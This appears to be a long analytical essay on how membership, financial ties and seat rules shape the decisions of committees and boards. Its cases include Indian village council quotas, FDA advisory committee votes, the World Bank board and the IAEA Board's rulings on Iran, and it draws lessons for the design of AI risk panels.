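The closest thing to an experiment on a governing board took place in rural India. A constitutional amendment in the early 1990s gave village councils more control over spending and required states to reserve a third of council chief posts for women. Officials listed the councils by an old administrative number and reserved every third post, moving one place down the list at the next election. The selection of councils therefore did not depend on the views of villagers or candidates.

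Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, compared 54 reserved councils with 107 others in a district of West Bengal, and 40 reserved villages with 60 others in a district of Rajasthan. They measured what each sex wanted by counting villagers' formal requests to the council. Drinking water accounted for 31% of women's requests for public works in West Bengal and 17% of men's. Women also asked for better roads more often than men did in West Bengal, but less often in Rajasthan.

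Spending followed the women's requests. In West Bengal, villages under a reserved council had an average of 23.8 new or repaired water facilities, against 14.7 elsewhere, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17. In Rajasthan the averages were 7.3 and 4.7. Roads were in good condition in 41% of the reserved villages in West Bengal and 23% of the others. In Rajasthan they were slightly worse under reserved councils, at 90% against 98%. A general difference in competence between male and female chiefs is unlikely to explain the opposite results for roads in the two states. Men in West Bengal asked for irrigation far more often than women did, so reservation was predicted to reduce investment in it, but it had no detectable effect.

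The chief has one vote among many and no veto, but she is the only member with a full-time post, and villagers bring their requests to her. West Bengal had already reserved a third of the ordinary council seats for women in 1993, which raised their share to 36%. But women became chief in only 196 of 3,324 councils, and observers considered the reform a disappointment. Nobody tested that judgement by random assignment, but it fits the suspicion that the chair of SC 42, even without a vote, may affect a standard more than several ordinary delegates do.

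Two chiefs who agree on the facts can still choose differently between wells and roads, though, because their priorities differ. The study is therefore better evidence about which hazards a body would examine, or what level of risk it would accept, than about how it would estimate severity. Chattopadhyay and Duflo also point out that they compared reserved with unreserved councils within a system of rotating quotas, rather than a country that has quotas with one that has none.

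### What only one member knows

Members of a court or council receive roughly the same papers, but one member of an AI panel may have seen test results that nobody else has. Psychologists have studied this situation since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus began a series of experiments on what is now called the hidden profile. The experimenters give some facts to every member of a group and others to only one member, so that the best choice is apparent only when the members combine what they know.

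Suppose three people must decide whether to issue a warning about an AI system. They all know the same three reassuring facts, and each also knows two worrying facts that the others don't. Each therefore counts three reasons to clear the system and two to warn, so they all arrive in favour of clearing it, even though together they know six reasons to warn and only three to clear. They can reach the wrong answer this way even if they are all honest and none of them holds shares in a company.

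Discussion often fails to correct this. Groups spend most of their time on what everyone already knew and often miss what only one member knows. Lu, Yuan and McLeod confirmed this pattern in a 2012 meta-analysis of these experiments. Probability explains part of it. If each member of a ten-person panel has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all ten will come up 97% of the time, and a fact known to only one will come up 30% of the time. A larger panel widens the gap. When a fact that only one member knows does come up, no one else can confirm it, and members who already agree have little reason to discuss it further.

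If a developer's employee is the only panel member who knows the results of the developer's internal tests, two things can go wrong. She may slant her report, as in the biased-informant model, or she may report honestly and the other members may barely discuss what she says. Removing her would prevent the first problem, but the panel would lose the information unless it could get it another way. Sending the full results to every member before the meeting would reduce both problems, because all the members would know the results and could check them.

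Miller and Curry (2017), in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, found that appeal court judges are especially likely to vote in line with a colleague's ideological position when that colleague specialises in the area of law concerned. Group members may therefore overlook an expert's facts, as in hidden-profile experiments, but still follow her conclusion. That combination would be especially harmful on a panel that depends on one company's engineer. However, the two findings come from very different settings, and hidden-profile groups usually work on invented problems with little at stake.

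### From judges and villagers to AI committees

None of these studies assigned seats on an AI body by lot, so applying them to one takes judgement. The largest gap is evidence on financial interests, because judges with a disqualifying interest withdraw from the case. The court studies therefore compare people who hold different opinions but should gain nothing from the result. They show that members' views can alter decisions, but not what further effect a salary or shareholding has. The randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat is more relevant to that question because it changed who paid the people measuring pollution.

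Expertise does not seem to remove the effect of membership. Appeal judges are highly trained, must give reasons and are bound by precedent, yet their votes still vary with their colleagues. AI committees are less constrained, because many of the risks have no agreed measurement method yet. Their membership probably matters more on such questions, and less where a recognised test gives a clear answer.

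Judges also work together for years, which gives them a reason to avoid conflict and save their dissents for cases they care about. Members of a standards committee are in much the same position. Jurors disband after the verdict, yet the make-up of the jury pool affected their decisions too. Working together for years may strengthen the pressure to agree, but membership appears to affect decisions even without it.

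Voting instructions are a greater limit on the comparison with courts. Nobody tells a judge or juror how to vote, but a delegate in SC 42 casts a vote that her national standards body may have settled months earlier, and colleagues cannot persuade her to change it. The kind of influence found in courts is therefore more likely in working groups and on expert panels, where people take part as individuals. Even there, an engineer may know which outcome her employer prefers.

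Group size also matters, because a judge on a panel of three has a third of the votes, while a member of the UN panel is one of 40. A single employee of an AI developer would probably change the UN panel's conclusions less than a single judge changes a court's, unless she also drafts the chapter or holds the only data.

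## Statistical studies of votes, financial ties and board seats

Studies of courts cannot show how a financial interest affects a vote. The committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offer better evidence, because some members vote while they have ties to the companies affected. However, the FDA chooses these members rather than drawing them by lot, and it keeps out those with the largest interests, so studies of their votes again face the selection problem.

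### Votes on new drugs

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, staffed mostly by doctors and scientists from outside the agency. They advise it on questions such as whether to approve a new drug, but the FDA makes the decision. Members disclose their investments, consulting fees and research grants before the meeting, an official reads out the relevant ties at the start, and a public transcript records how each member voted. AI bodies rarely publish such detailed records.

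Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the transcripts of 221 FDA advisory meetings held from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened in 2001 to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure. At least one adviser disclosed a financial tie at 73% of the meetings, but recusals occurred in only about 1% of appearances. The vote analysis covered the 76 meetings where advisers voted yes or no on a particular drug.

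The study compared the votes of members with and without financial ties at the same meeting. They were all voting on the same drug, so differences between drugs could not distort the comparison. The study reports a relative risk, which is the probability that a member with ties voted for the drug divided by the probability for a member without ties. A relative risk of 1.10 means that members with ties were 10% more likely to vote for the drug, for example 66% of them compared with 60% of the others.

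The FDA later paid a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to extend the study. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) combined Public Citizen's data with later meetings and with votes on medical devices and biological products such as vaccines, for a total of 172 meetings. In the table, the sponsor is the company whose product the committee was reviewing.

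| Member's tie | Relative risk of a vote for the product, 2001–2004 (Lurie and colleagues) | Relative risk, 2001–2008 (Ackerley and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17) | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.21) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference. The link is weak in both studies. Lurie himself, who had since held a senior post at the FDA, called it "small" in testimony for the consumer group CSPI (2024).

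Members with ties to a competitor leaned towards approval, while members with ties to the sponsor, if anything, leaned against it. Because a new drug takes sales from its rivals, the FDA concluded that advisers tend to vote against their own financial interests. Ackerley and colleagues interpreted the votes the same way and found no evidence that having a financial interest makes members more likely to vote in its favour.

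Lurie and colleagues offered other explanations. Their estimate for sponsor ties came from only 11 meetings, and the FDA may have screened out more of the members with serious ties to sponsors. A tie to any drug company might also indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the last would matter most for AI. Approving one company's drug can hurt another company, whereas a standard on AI risk usually binds every developer. Employees of rival developers would then mostly share a reason to prefer a loose limit, and the FDA's argument about competitors would not apply.

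### Biased votes and unchanged outcomes

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the members who had ties, and the majority did not change at any meeting. John Calfee, an economist at the business-oriented American Enterprise Institute who sometimes consulted for industry, welcomed this result, telling the Los Angeles Times in *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* that such conflicts were "apparently not very important". The result covers only the 76 meetings with a suitable vote, of which only 43 had anyone to exclude, but the newspaper applied it to all 221 meetings.

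In a larger study of 139 meetings, Ackerley and colleagues found that excluding members with financial ties would have changed seven outcomes. Four majorities would have become tied votes, two tied votes would have become majorities (one for the product and one against), and one majority would have reversed. The reversed vote was in May 2007, when a committee decided by nine to six that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, would exceed its risks for children aged 12 to 59 months with no history of wheezing. For the result to reverse, members with financial ties must have cast at least four of the nine votes in favour.

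Financial ties can easily bias individual votes without changing the outcome. Suppose 13 advisers vote on a drug and three of them have financial ties. If the other ten are each as likely to vote for the drug as against it, and financial ties raise the chance of a vote for it from 50% to 60% for the other three, the chance of a majority for the drug rises from 50% to 57%. If the drug is plainly good, so that the ten each have an 80% chance of voting for it and the three each have an 86% chance, the chance of a majority rises only from 99.3% to 99.5%. The bias matters when the vote is close, and 34 of the 76 votes in the 2006 study were unanimous.

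The recount is also a weaker test than it sounds, because it leaves everyone else's vote unchanged. American appeal judges vote differently depending on who sits with them, and advisers may do the same. Lurie told the Los Angeles Times that someone without a conflict may be influenced by a neighbour who has one. Both studies looked for such an effect by testing whether votes were more favourable at meetings with a larger share of conflicted members, and neither found a reliable link. But this comparison lacks the main strength of the comparison within meetings, which is that all the members are considering the same drug.

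In the recount, excluding members with ties made the margin less favourable to the drug in 31 of the 43 meetings. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because much of the change is arithmetic. Removing three people from a 12–0 vote leaves 9–0, whatever their reasons for voting as they did. When Ackerley and colleagues set unanimous votes aside, excluding members with ties to the sponsor made the margin less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

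Both samples omit a 2005 meeting at which an FDA committee reviewed the dangers of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% among advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting took place after the period that Lurie and colleagues studied, and the FDA had classed it as a general meeting rather than one about a specific product. A single case that became famous for its result cannot show what usually happens, but it suggests that the samples left out the meetings most like an AI risk panel, those about a hazard common to a whole class of products.

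### A tie to one company

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated advisers whose only ties were to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

Her results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds of voting for the sponsor were 1.49 times as high for advisers with ties only to the sponsor as for advisers with no ties. If advisers with no ties vote for the sponsor 60% of the time, their odds are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Advisers with ties only to the sponsor then have odds of 1.5 × 1.49, or about 2.2, which is a probability of 69%.

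Members who served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had an odds ratio of 4.97 for voting in the sponsor's favor. This raises the probability of such a vote from 60% to 88%, rather than multiplying it by five. If the starting probability were 90%, it would rise only to 98%.

The size of that effect is very uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.005 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 15. But even the lower end would be a real bias. The result fits the idea that a continuing relationship with one company affects judgement more than a small shareholding does.

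Advisers with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties produce bias and mixed ones do not. This is plausible, because an adviser whom five companies want to hire depends on none of them. But the evidence is weaker than her conclusion suggests. The confidence interval around 1.16 runs from about 0.8 to 1.75, which includes the odds ratio of 1.49 for advisers with exclusive ties, so the two groups may not differ.

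Exclusive ties are more relevant to AI bodies, because an engineer employed by a developer gets her whole salary from one company. None of these studies measured the effect of an employee's vote. Industry representatives on FDA committees have no vote, and researchers left them out. An employee's bias could well be larger than a consultant's, but that is an extrapolation.

### What exclusion did to expertise

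In 2007, Congress passed a law limiting how many waivers the FDA could grant to let committee members with conflicts of interest take part. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, studied votes on drug approval and the law's effect. Using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, they found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval. Using a broader definition, they found a significant negative link, meaning that advisers with ties were less likely to vote for approval. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reported "little significant evidence" that advisers vote in their financial interests. An adviser's level of expertise was a better predictor of her vote.

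After the law took effect, the average expertise of committee members fell sharply and votes for approval rose. Supporters of the law had wanted fewer votes for approval, because they feared that members with financial ties were too willing to approve drugs. The votes may have risen because less expert members find it harder to challenge a company's presentation.

The fall in expertise is easier to attribute to the law than the rise in approvals. The drugs the committees reviewed may have changed, and the voting procedure did change. According to *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010), a 2007 reform replaced spoken votes with simultaneous ones. Before then, members who voted late had already heard others' votes. A change in votes after 2007 could therefore reflect the new procedure as well as the new members.

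Experts and companies seek each other out. Kyle and Camara note in *Experts and Financial Ties* that ties to industry may go together with relevant expertise, which makes it hard to tell whether a tie or the knowledge behind it explains a vote. In a survey reported in *Conflicted scientists* (McComas, 2005), many FDA advisers were more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts. Lurie and colleagues, however, pointed out that seven of 16 committees had kept the share of appearances by people with conflicts at or below 20%, and argued that with enough effort the FDA could find qualified people without ties. This is compatible with Kyle and Camara's point if some specialties have many independent experts and others, probably including frontier AI, have few.

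### Who paid for the studies

The sponsors of this research had their own interests. Public Citizen wanted stricter rules, and the FDA was defending a process it ran. Before their 2019 article, the same two economists wrote *FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec and Cooper, 2015) for the Searle Civil Justice Institute at George Mason University. The institute belongs to a centre that takes corporate donations. A lawyer from the drug company Pfizer sat on the institute's board of overseers, which helps choose research topics and reviews every report.

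Their report used the FDA's final decisions to measure whether votes were right. It found that advisers with conflicts were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with a decision to approve a drug, and suggested that limiting such members may lower the quality of committees. But an adviser who voted for every drug would never disagree with an approval, so this figure alone could reflect either good judgement or leniency. The FDA also decides after hearing the committee, so the benchmark partly depends on the votes it is used to judge.

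The report's second benchmark was the stock market. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, had found that committee meetings have weak or insignificant effects on the share prices of the companies concerned, which suggests that a member who owns shares has little to gain from her vote. However, prices also barely move when investors have predicted the result, and a consultant's fees depend more on the company's goodwill than on its share price.

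None of this makes the findings wrong, and the estimates differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. The consumer group and the agency's contractor got similar numbers from overlapping data, and Cooper and Golec also found a weak positive link when they used the FDA's definition. The disagreement is mainly about how much bias is tolerable. Lurie argued that nobody would accept this level of bias in a jury, while Calfee saw it as proof that leading doctors put their reputations first. Lurie also overstated the result in his paper, where he interpreted the relative risk of 1.10 as a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug. The figure describes a single member's vote.

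### The position in 2026

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (*Value in Health*, 2026), covers 18 studies. The evidence for a link between members' financial ties and their votes was mixed, and some studies found no significant link. The clearest pattern was among members of the public who spoke at the hearings but had no vote. Those with financial ties were much more likely to testify in favour of the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1.

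Companies pay for some of these speakers to travel and presumably invite people who like the product, so the figure probably reflects who comes to the hearing more than any change of mind. Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* reports that 43% of public speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, in a study of 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023. Neither set of figures shows how much their testimony affects votes.

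Conflicts of interest among voting members have become less common. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office examined 17 meetings on opioid drugs held between June 2018 and May 2025. Of 496 invitations to members, 15 ended in recusal, and one member took part under a financial waiver. Across all FDA committees, fewer than 4% of participants received waivers each year from 2015 to 2024, although Congress had removed its cap on waivers in 2012. New data will be of little use for measuring the effect of large financial ties, because so few people who have them now vote.

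Outsiders also cannot see how the FDA makes these choices. According to GAO, in 2019 the agency withdrew its guidance on judging financial conflicts, and it had not replaced it by March 2026. In April 2025 the head of the FDA announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from the committees where the law allowed. These representatives had no vote, so removing them could affect decisions only by changing the discussion, which the studies of votes did not cover.

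Financial ties can also pass through organisations that appear independent. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that at 38% of meetings from 2013 to 2022, at least one member representing patients or consumers was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. A seat for civil society may therefore not offset a seat for industry, and a count of company employees would have missed these members. The study counted ties but did not examine votes.

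### Approval and underrated risk

An adviser who votes to approve a drug may still think it risky. Her vote depends on how likely she thinks the side effects are, how much she thinks the drug helps and what level of danger she thinks patients should accept. An adviser with a tie to the sponsor might estimate the danger as her colleagues do but think more highly of the benefits. Her colleagues might also be wrong to be more cautious than she is.

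To tell whether members underrate a risk, a researcher would need each member's estimate of it and a later measurement of the actual harm. Suppose members with ties expect a serious heart problem in one patient in 1,000, members without ties expect one in 400, and the true rate turns out to be one in 500. The first group put the risk at half its true level, and the second put it 25% too high. If the true rate were instead one in 1,000, the members with ties would be right and the others too pessimistic. None of the FDA studies has these data. They can show that ties go together with favourable votes, but not which group misjudged the risk.

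*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations*, a systematic review in the *BMJ* (Nejstgaard and colleagues, 2020), pooled studies of medical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Documents by people with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). For committee reports alone the figure was 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45), and this estimate is probably not independent of the FDA studies. The pooled result makes it less likely that the link is specific to one agency. But the review measured whether recommendations were favourable, and people can favour a drug or device without misjudging its harm.

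### Accounting rules and World Bank loans

The boards studied outside medicine do work more like that of AI bodies, but the outcomes researchers measured are no closer to judgements of AI risk. In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, Allen and Ramanna (2013) studied the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules for American companies. They asked whether members' backgrounds predicted the content of the standards they proposed.

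Members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that made accounts more relevant to investors but less reliable, partly because they favoured fair-value methods. These methods record an asset at an estimate of its current market price instead of the price the company paid for it. The estimate is more up to date but easier to get wrong or manipulate.

Board members give up their previous jobs when they join, so salaries from those jobs cannot explain the pattern. Former bankers may still think as bankers do. If the finding also applies to AI bodies, a rule that bars developers' current employees but admits former ones would leave part of the effect in place. But the study doesn't show that former bankers underrated any risk. Relevance and reliability are both legitimate aims, and the study measured them using large audit firms' comments on the proposals,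 which reflect the firms' own concerns.

Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, compared developing countries that had a seat on the World Bank's board with those that did not. The comparison was possible because most member countries seldom or never sit on the board. Countries with a seat received roughly twice as much lending from the bank's main lending arm, or about $60 million extra on average. The study found no significant effect on money from the International Development Association, the part of the bank that serves the poorest countries. The association allocates much of its money by formula, which may leave board members less to influence.

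Kaja and Werker think that boardroom culture is a more likely cause of the extra lending than voting power. A single borrower's voting weight is small, and directors who meet every week may be reluctant to oppose a loan to a colleague's country. The extra lending benefits the country that holds the seat, but they did not examine whether the board misjudged the chance that these loans would fail. A state with a large AI industry might similarly use a seat to win favourable treatment for its companies without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

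## The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves seats on its governing board for states that lead in nuclear technology. This rule is the closest precedent for reserving seats on an AI body for states with large AI industries. The Agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material to check that none of it goes into weapons. When inspectors find undeclared nuclear work, the 35 states on the Board of Governors decide whether the state has broken its obligations and whether to report it to the UN Security Council. These decisions are closer to judgements of danger than the World Bank's lending decisions are, and the Board made many of them by recorded vote.

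### Seats for the technically advanced

Every year the outgoing Board designates the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials", chiefly uranium. The General Conference, where all member states sit, elects the rest of the Board by region. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traced the rule through seven decades of documents, many from the Agency's archives.

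From the start, the rule for choosing the Board mixed technical rank with geography. The first Board, in 1957, had 23 members. Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States took five seats as the most advanced states in the world. The Agency's Statute also gave a seat to the most advanced state in each region that those five did not cover, which brought in Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan. Three more designated seats went to Czechoslovakia and Portugal as uranium producers and to Sweden as a supplier of technical assistance. The General Conference elected the other ten members.

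| From | Seats | Designated as most advanced | Other designated | Elected | Designated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 23 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 57% |
| 1963 | 25 | 10 | 3 | 12 | 52% |
| 1973 | 34 | 12 | 0 | 22 | 35% |
| 1984 | 35 | 13 | 0 | 22 | 37% |
| 1999 amendment, not in force | 43 | 18 | 0 | 25 | 42% |

States disagreed from the beginning about the criteria for a seat, and they tended to favour those on which they did well. In 1956 Belgium, whose colony in the Congo mined much of the West's uranium, argued that producers should have seats "as a right", since the Agency could not exist without them. By 1969 the Congo was independent, and Belgium wanted installed nuclear generating capacity and work on the fuel cycle to count. In 1977 Niger made the producers' argument for Africa, calling it absurd that regions with the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard. The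 United States wanted technical advancement and financial contributions to count alongside geography. Bangladesh replied that the Americans had found a new definition of fair geographical distribution "which relied on abundance of technical knowledge".

India's delegate raised a more basic objection in 1956, warning that a Board dominated by a few industrially advanced countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. India nevertheless received one of the designated seats and still held it in 1973. Egypt asked that states claiming superiority in atomic energy be required to prove it.

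Because the outgoing Board makes the designations, members that already have these seats help to decide who keeps them. All ten states designated as most advanced in 1957 were on the list again in 1963 and 1973, except that Argentina held Brazil's place in 1963. In 1969 the United States said that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members". But technical rank did not always decide who was designated. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt in place of South Africa because of apartheid, although South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry.

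### Why the Board stopped growing

Newly independent states soon wanted more of the elected seats. In 1961 the General Conference approved two extra seats to improve representation, but at the same session again failed to elect an African candidate. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, an arrangement that some members called "second-class membership". A larger expansion in 1973 abolished the special seats for producers and made Africa a region of its own.

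Adding a technically advanced state was much easier. Mayhew reports that when China joined the Agency in 1984, the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to create another designated seat. By then, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian states had been asking for more elected seats for seven years. In 1988 a working group tried six ways of dividing the seats, including by population, nuclear power development and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s an expert group found fair support for a list of criteria for designation but could not agree on how to weight them.

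The General Conference approved an enlargement of the Board to 43 seats in 1999, but it has not entered into force because two-thirds of member states must first accept it. By 2025, 68 of the required 120 had done so. The total rose by eight between 2017 and 2025. At that pace, the remaining 52 acceptances would take about half a century, and the target rises as new states join. The amendment also requires the Board and the General Conference each to approve, by a 90% majority, a list that assigns every member state to a region. Twelve states currently belong to no regional group and therefore cannot stand for election.

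The amendment would help developing countries less than its size suggests, because five of the eight new seats would be designated, raising the designated share of the Board from 37% to 42%. The Board has also become less representative of the membership, as the share of member states with a seat has fallen from 38% in 1957 (23 of 60) to 19% now (35 of about 180).

This history shows that governments thought seats on the Board mattered. In 1961 the Soviet Union complained of an "automatic voting majority" for the Western powers and their allies. But the history cannot show that a different seat rule would have led to different findings about dangerous nuclear work. The Board first found a state, Iraq, in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, the treaty that allows inspections, in 1991. By then the Board had reached its present size. The same seat rule has applied to every such finding,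 so there are no findings under an earlier rule to compare.

### Inspectors find facts and states vote on them

The inspectors and other technical staff work in the Secretariat under the Director General, who reports their findings to the Board. The Board decides how to interpret the findings and how to respond. It can accept every measurement in a report and still decline to call the inspected state non-compliant.

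The Secretariat is not fully separate from the Board. The Board appoints the Secretariat's head, the Director General, with the General Conference's agreement. *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* (Fyhr, 2024) quotes a rule that places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board". Board members could therefore influence which questions the Secretariat pursues without changing its measurements.

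Most decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, and the budget needs two-thirds. The Board usually tries to reach consensus, but Fyhr, who works at Finland's mission to the UN organisations in Vienna, notes that votes have become more frequent in the past few years.

Abstentions do not count as votes, which can make a bloc of members much stronger. If all 35 members vote yes or no, a resolution needs 18 yes votes, so the 13 designated members would be five short even if they all agreed. If 12 members abstain and one is absent, 12 of the remaining 22 votes are enough, and the designated members could pass a resolution by themselves. But they rarely agree on the hardest cases, because they include Russia and China as well as the United States and its allies.

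### Libya, South Korea, Egypt and Iran

Between 2004 and 2006, the Board dealt with four states that had failed to declare nuclear work. *Safeguards, Strategic Behavior, and Great Power Competition* (Rotte, Alberty and colleagues, 2026) examines these cases and concludes that alliance politics may make the Agency less effective. It argues that great powers may protect a state that breaks the rules if that state is strategically useful to them. The table compares this explanation with the simpler one that the facts of the cases differed.

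| State | Undeclared work | The Board's decision | If alliances explain it | If the facts explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Enrichment equipment and a weapon design from a smuggling network | Non-compliance (March 2004), reported to the Security Council for information only | The United States and Britain wanted to reward a former adversary | The programme was grave, but Libya had given it up and let inspectors in |
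| South Korea | About 0.2 g of enriched uranium and 0.7 g of plutonium | Serious concern, but no finding of non-compliance (November 2004) | It is an American ally | The amounts were tiny and the experiments had stopped |
| Egypt | Unreported uranium and small irradiation experiments | No finding of non-compliance (March 2005) | It is an American partner and receives American aid | The work was small in scale and Egypt cooperated |
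| Iran | An enrichment programme hidden for 18 years | Non-compliance (September 2005), reported to the Security Council (February 2006) | It is an American adversary | The programme was large and the concealment long |

The two explanations predict almost the same decisions. The two states with American protection had also done the least undeclared nuclear work, while Iran had a hostile relationship with Washington and a large hidden programme. Separating the explanations would require an American ally with a large secret programme, or an adversary with a few milligrams of uranium, and none of the four states fits. Libya comes closest, because the Board treated it gently even though its violations were among the most serious. But Libya's decision to disarm also repaired its relations with Washington and London, so its case does not settle the question.

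South Korea's case gives some support to the alliance explanation. Its scientists had enriched a little of the uranium to 77%, not far below weapons grade, and had not declared the work. The small quantity is a good reason to think the danger was low, but a weaker reason to avoid the word "non-compliance", since South Korea was required to declare the work whatever the amount.

The timing of the Iranian decision is better evidence that politics mattered. The Board based its September 2005 finding on breaches that the Director General had reported in November 2003, so it had known the essential facts for 22 months. It held back while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran, and acted only after Iran restarted its uranium conversion plant in August 2005. Governments seem to have used the finding as a bargaining tool, which may have been sensible diplomacy but was not a purely technical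 judgement.

These three cases do not show that the Board's membership affected its conclusions. Membership changes once a year, at the General Conference in September. The Board considered South Korea's case in November 2004, Egypt's in March 2005 and Iran's on 24 September 2005, two days before that year's conference opened. The same 35 states therefore handled all three cases and reached different conclusions. Something other than membership must explain the difference, perhaps the facts, the alliances or the state of the negotiations. A Board with different members might still have been harsher or milder in all three cases.

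South Korea was one of the Board's 35 members when the Board decided how to describe South Korea's own conduct. An FDA adviser with a comparable interest in a decision would probably have had to withdraw from it. Ten months later, South Korea voted to find Iran in non-compliance.

### Twenty-one years of votes on Iran

The Board adopted resolutions on Iran without a vote for two years before first voting on one in 2005. It meets in private, so the public often learns the vote counts from diplomats. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* gives the count for June 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* gives the count for September.

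| Date | Main content | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finds non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Venezuela |
| 4 February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
| 27 November 2009 | Demands a halt to work on a second enrichment plant | 25 | 3 | 6 | Cuba, Malaysia, Venezuela |
| 18 November 2011 | Expresses concern about possible weapons work | 32 | 2 | 1 | Cuba, Ecuador |
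| 13 September 2012 | Calls for cooperation with inspectors | 31 | 1 | 3 | Cuba |
| 19 June 2020 | Calls for access to two sites | 25 | 2 | 7 | China, Russia |
| 8 June 2022 | Calls for answers about uranium traces | 30 | 2 | 3 | China, Russia |
| 17 November 2022 | Repeats the call more urgently | 26 | 2 | 5 | China, Russia |
| 5 June 2024 | Calls for more cooperation | 20 | 2 | 12 | China, Russia |
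| 21 November 2024 | Asks for a comprehensive report | 19 | 3 | 12 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
| 12 June 2025 | Finds non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
| 20 November 2025 | Demands information on uranium stocks | 19 | 3 | 12 | China, Niger, Russia |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeats that demand | 21 | 3 | 10 | China, Niger, Russia |
| 9 September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | China, Niger, Russia |

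A finding of non-compliance does not by itself send a case to the Security Council. According to NIAC, an Iranian American advocacy group, the Board found Iran non-compliant in 2005 and reported it to the Council in 2006, then took the same two steps in 2025 and 2026. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the second finding to June 2026, but the Board made it on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The date matters because the finding concerned years of unexplained uranium traces, not Iran's later refusal to let inspectors into the damaged plants.

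China and Russia abstained in 2005, supported every resolution put to a vote from 2006 to 2012 and have opposed every one since 2020. They held designated seats throughout, so the seat rule cannot explain the change.

The seriousness of the facts does not explain it well either. In February 2006 Iran had not yet enriched uranium on any significant scale. By June 2025, the Agency estimated, it had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Worse relations between the two countries and the West are a more likely cause, which supports Rotte and colleagues' argument.

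In September 2026, China and Russia joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. In another joint statement, reported in Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, the three governments said that military attacks had made normal inspections impracticable. The attacks are a difference from 2006 and could justify more patience about access, but they cannot explain the opposing votes of 2020, 2022 and 2024, which took place before the attacks.

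In the three most recent votes, support rose from 19 members to 21 and then 23. New members cannot have caused the rise, because all three votes took place between two General Conferences and so had the same 35 voters. Possible causes include the inspectors' growing loss of information, lobbying, and differences between the texts.

One can also recount the votes without the designated members, as researchers did with conflicted advisers at the FDA. On that count, the resolution of 9 September 2026 would still have passed. Of the 23 states that voted in favour, at most 11 were designated members, because there are 13 designated seats and China and Russia, which hold two of them, voted against. At least 12 elected members therefore voted in favour, and only one, Niger, voted against.

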